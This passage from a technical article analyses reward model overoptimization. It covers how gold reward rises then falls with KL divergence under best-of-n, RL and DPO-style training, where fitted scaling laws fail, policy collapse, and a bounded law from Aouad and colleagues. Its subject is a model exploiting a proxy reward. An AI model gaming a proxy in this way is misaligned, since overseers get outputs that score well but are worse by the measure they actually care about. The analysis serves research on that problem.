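The gold score rises and then falls, as in the experiments, but the curve ends at a KL of 3.00 nats and a gold score of −1. A best-of-n curve drawn through the first, second and fourth rows would give a gold score of about −6.5 at 10 nats, but no policy can have that KL from this reference, and every output has a higher gold score than that.

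The endpoint needn't be bad. If D had a gold score of 3, the curve would rise throughout. By the limits above, the curves for both best-of-n and the penalized optimum end at the average gold score of the top-scoring outputs, weighted by their reference probabilities.

Reward optimization ends at the output with the highest proxy score. If the proxy's score is never off by more than $E$ for any output, this output's gold score is at most $2E$ below the highest possible gold score, $G$. This is because the output with gold score $G$ has a proxy score of at least $G - E$. The endpoint's proxy score is at least as high, so its gold score is at least $G - 2E$. The loss is therefore finite, but it can still be catastrophic, because $E$ has to cover every possible output, including text unlike anything in the proxy's training data, and so can be very large.

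An example with invented coefficients shows where the reinforcement learning curve would have to fail. Suppose gold reward peaks at 100 nats, one standard deviation above the initial policy's score. The curve then returns to the starting score at 739 nats and falls five standard deviations below it at about 3,770 nats. If no output scores lower than that, the curve is wrong at any higher KL. The curve may end sooner, because the maximum KL could be as low as about 1,245 nats for 100-token outputs and Gemma 2's vocabulary.

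The reinforcement learning curve also fails near zero, where its slope is infinite. By Pinsker's inequality, which Aminian and colleagues use for best-of-n, the gain in expected reward is at most the range of possible rewards times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so the gain per unit of $d$ is bounded and the slope at zero can't be infinite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their form probably doesn't hold there. The alternatives they tried had a finite slope, but extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

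### Curves that stop early or turn back

A policy that collapses onto the highest-reward output can end up far below the maximum KL, because that output need not be the reference's least likely one. If the output is a typical 100-token story, the KL would be about 85 nats, while the maximum is over a thousand.

Further training can even lower the KL. Suppose a policy has collapsed onto an output with a surprisal of 372 nats, and training then finds a higher-scoring one with a surprisal of 85. When the policy gives each output half the time, its KL is 228 nats. Once it gives only the new output, its KL is 85. The reward rises throughout, but on a plot of reward against KL the run moves to the left. The same KL can then occur twice with different rewards, so the reward is no longer a function of $d$.

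In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL rose approximately monotonically with training, perhaps because the policies were still far from collapse. The KL of the penalized optimum also never falls as β shrinks. The KL can fall only in an actual training run, where the order in which the policy finds outputs depends on sampling.

Collapse also undermines one of their theoretical estimates. To predict the benefit of retraining the reward model periodically, they assume that $d$ adds up from one round to the next. Two rounds of 10 each would then total 20, or a KL of 400 nats. But if the policy collapses onto an output with a surprisal of 100 nats in the first round, and onto a different output with the same surprisal in the second, its KL from the original reference is still 100 nats.

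### Direct alignment algorithms

Direct alignment algorithms, such as DPO, train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these algorithms overoptimize too. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. They used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset in place of a gold reward.

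This win rate also rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak penalties, many runs did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse while their KL kept growing. The smallest model reached higher KLs than the larger ones and overoptimized almost immediately.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fit these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the 2022 formula. The data therefore support using $d$, the square root of KL, but don't settle which of the two formulas is right, even though the formulas predict very different declines at high KL. Neither can hold at arbitrarily high KL, because both would eventually predict a win rate below zero.

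Direct alignment also has a less predictable endpoint than reward maximization. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible outputs and two contradictory preference labels, one for the first output over the second and one for the reverse. The third output is never compared with another. The DPO loss depends only on the first two outputs' probabilities relative to the reference, so it doesn't determine the third's probability. If the reference gives the outputs probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the reference itself is optimal, with a KL of zero. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two is also optimal, with a KL of 0.11 nats. A policy that always gives the third is optimal in the limit, with a KL of 2.30 nats.

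The problem remains even when the labels are consistent. If one output is always preferred to another, the DPO loss keeps falling as the rejected output's probability approaches zero, whatever the penalty coefficient. IPO avoids this by targeting a fixed gap between the two, and in the experiments it generally had lower KLs and overoptimized less. In a toy problem with a single preference between two sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data, often concentrating it on a few of them.

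Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against the square root of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which they estimated from preferred summaries. The curves again rose and fell. A collapsed policy can't be plotted on this axis because its reverse divergence is infinite.

### A limit that levels off

The law that Aouad and colleagues proposed in September 2026 avoids an unbounded fall because it describes the best achievable gain, not what a particular training run achieves. Their model treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that the gain is at most

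$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those 2M. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the log of their number. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the gain can't exceed 5.2 standard deviations, and raising the KL budget above 13.3 nats doesn't increase this limit.

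A collapsed policy at 85 nats has the same limit on gold reward as one at 13.3 nats, but its actual gold reward could be far lower. The law therefore allows curves that rise and fall, as long as they stay below the limit.

Aouad and colleagues mainly tested how the gain depends on the amount of data. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The square root of log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold reward without label noise, and about 95 to 96 percent with it. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fit about equally well, so the high percentages don't establish the exact shape.

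The tested KLs were small. Best-of-n went up to n = 8,192, or 8 nats by the usual formula. The other method reweighted a pool of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, starting from equal weights. Its calculated KL could be at most log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, reached when all the weight is on one response, although that response could have a surprisal of hundreds of nats under the model that generated it. Aouad and colleagues leave tests on trained policies to future work.
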